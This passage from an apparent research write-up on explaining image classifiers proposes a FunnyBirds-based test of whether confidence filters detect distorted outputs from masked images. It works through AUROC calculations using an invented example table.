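A confidence filter assumes that distorted outputs come with low confidence. Images like the FunnyBirds would allow researchers to test that assumption before they compute any explanation:

1. Take a network trained on birds with and without all their parts, but never on images with patches of fill.
2. Choose some parts to hide. Render one reference image without those parts, and make a masked image by covering them in the original.
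3. Record the target-class probability for both images. Label the masked image as distorted if the two differ by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.1.
4. Measure how well the confidence on the masked images separates undistorted from distorted ones, using the AUROC.
5. Repeat this separately for each fill and each masking level.

With five parts, there are 31 ways to hide at least one, so the 500 test images would give 15,500 pairs for each fill. Masking patches of the background as well would show whether the mask distorts the output when it hides nothing important.

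An invented set of five masked images shows what the test could reveal:

| Hidden | Target class, reference | Target class, masked | Confidence, masked | Distorted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | No |
| Beak and tail | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | No |
| Background only | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | No |
| Feet | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Wings | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |

The undistorted image has higher confidence than the distorted one in only two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than chance. A cut-off of 0.5 would drop two undistorted images and keep both distorted ones. The low probabilities for the birds without beaks are correct, because removing the beak removes evidence for the class.

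If the test instead used the original photograph as the reference for each masked image, as Sridhar and colleagues do when they fit MCal, it would label those two correct measurements as distorted.

AUROC should also be calculated separately for each masking level. Suppose one of four lightly masked images is distorted, and three of four heavily masked ones are. If confidence is 0.9 for every lightly masked image and 0.4 for every heavily masked one, it can't distinguish distorted from undistorted images within either level, so the AUROC is 0.5 for each. Pooling all eight images raises it to 0.75, even though confidence gives no information beyond how much of the image is hidden.

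A high AUROC at every level would support the filter's assumption, but the filter could still bias the explanation by removing most of the images that hide an important part. The final step is therefore to compute a LIME or RISE explanation from the reference images and check whether filtering the masked images brings their explanation closer to it. Dropping the same number of images at random would serve as a control.

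No published study appears to have run this test on a confidence filter. Picard and colleagues came closest. They tracked an out-of-distribution score at each masking step and for each fill, which measured how unusual the images were, but they had no reference for what the network should have returned.

Results from another kind of altered image suggest that the AUROC could fall well below 0.5. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 networks on images with small changes designed to cause errors. The AUROC of confidence for separating clean from altered images was 0.37 for the weakest changes and 0.02 for the strongest, because the attack had made the networks very confident in the wrong class. Random masks aren't designed to cause such errors, so the AUROC may be much higher for them, but a search that keeps the masks with the highest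 probabilities could have a similar problem.
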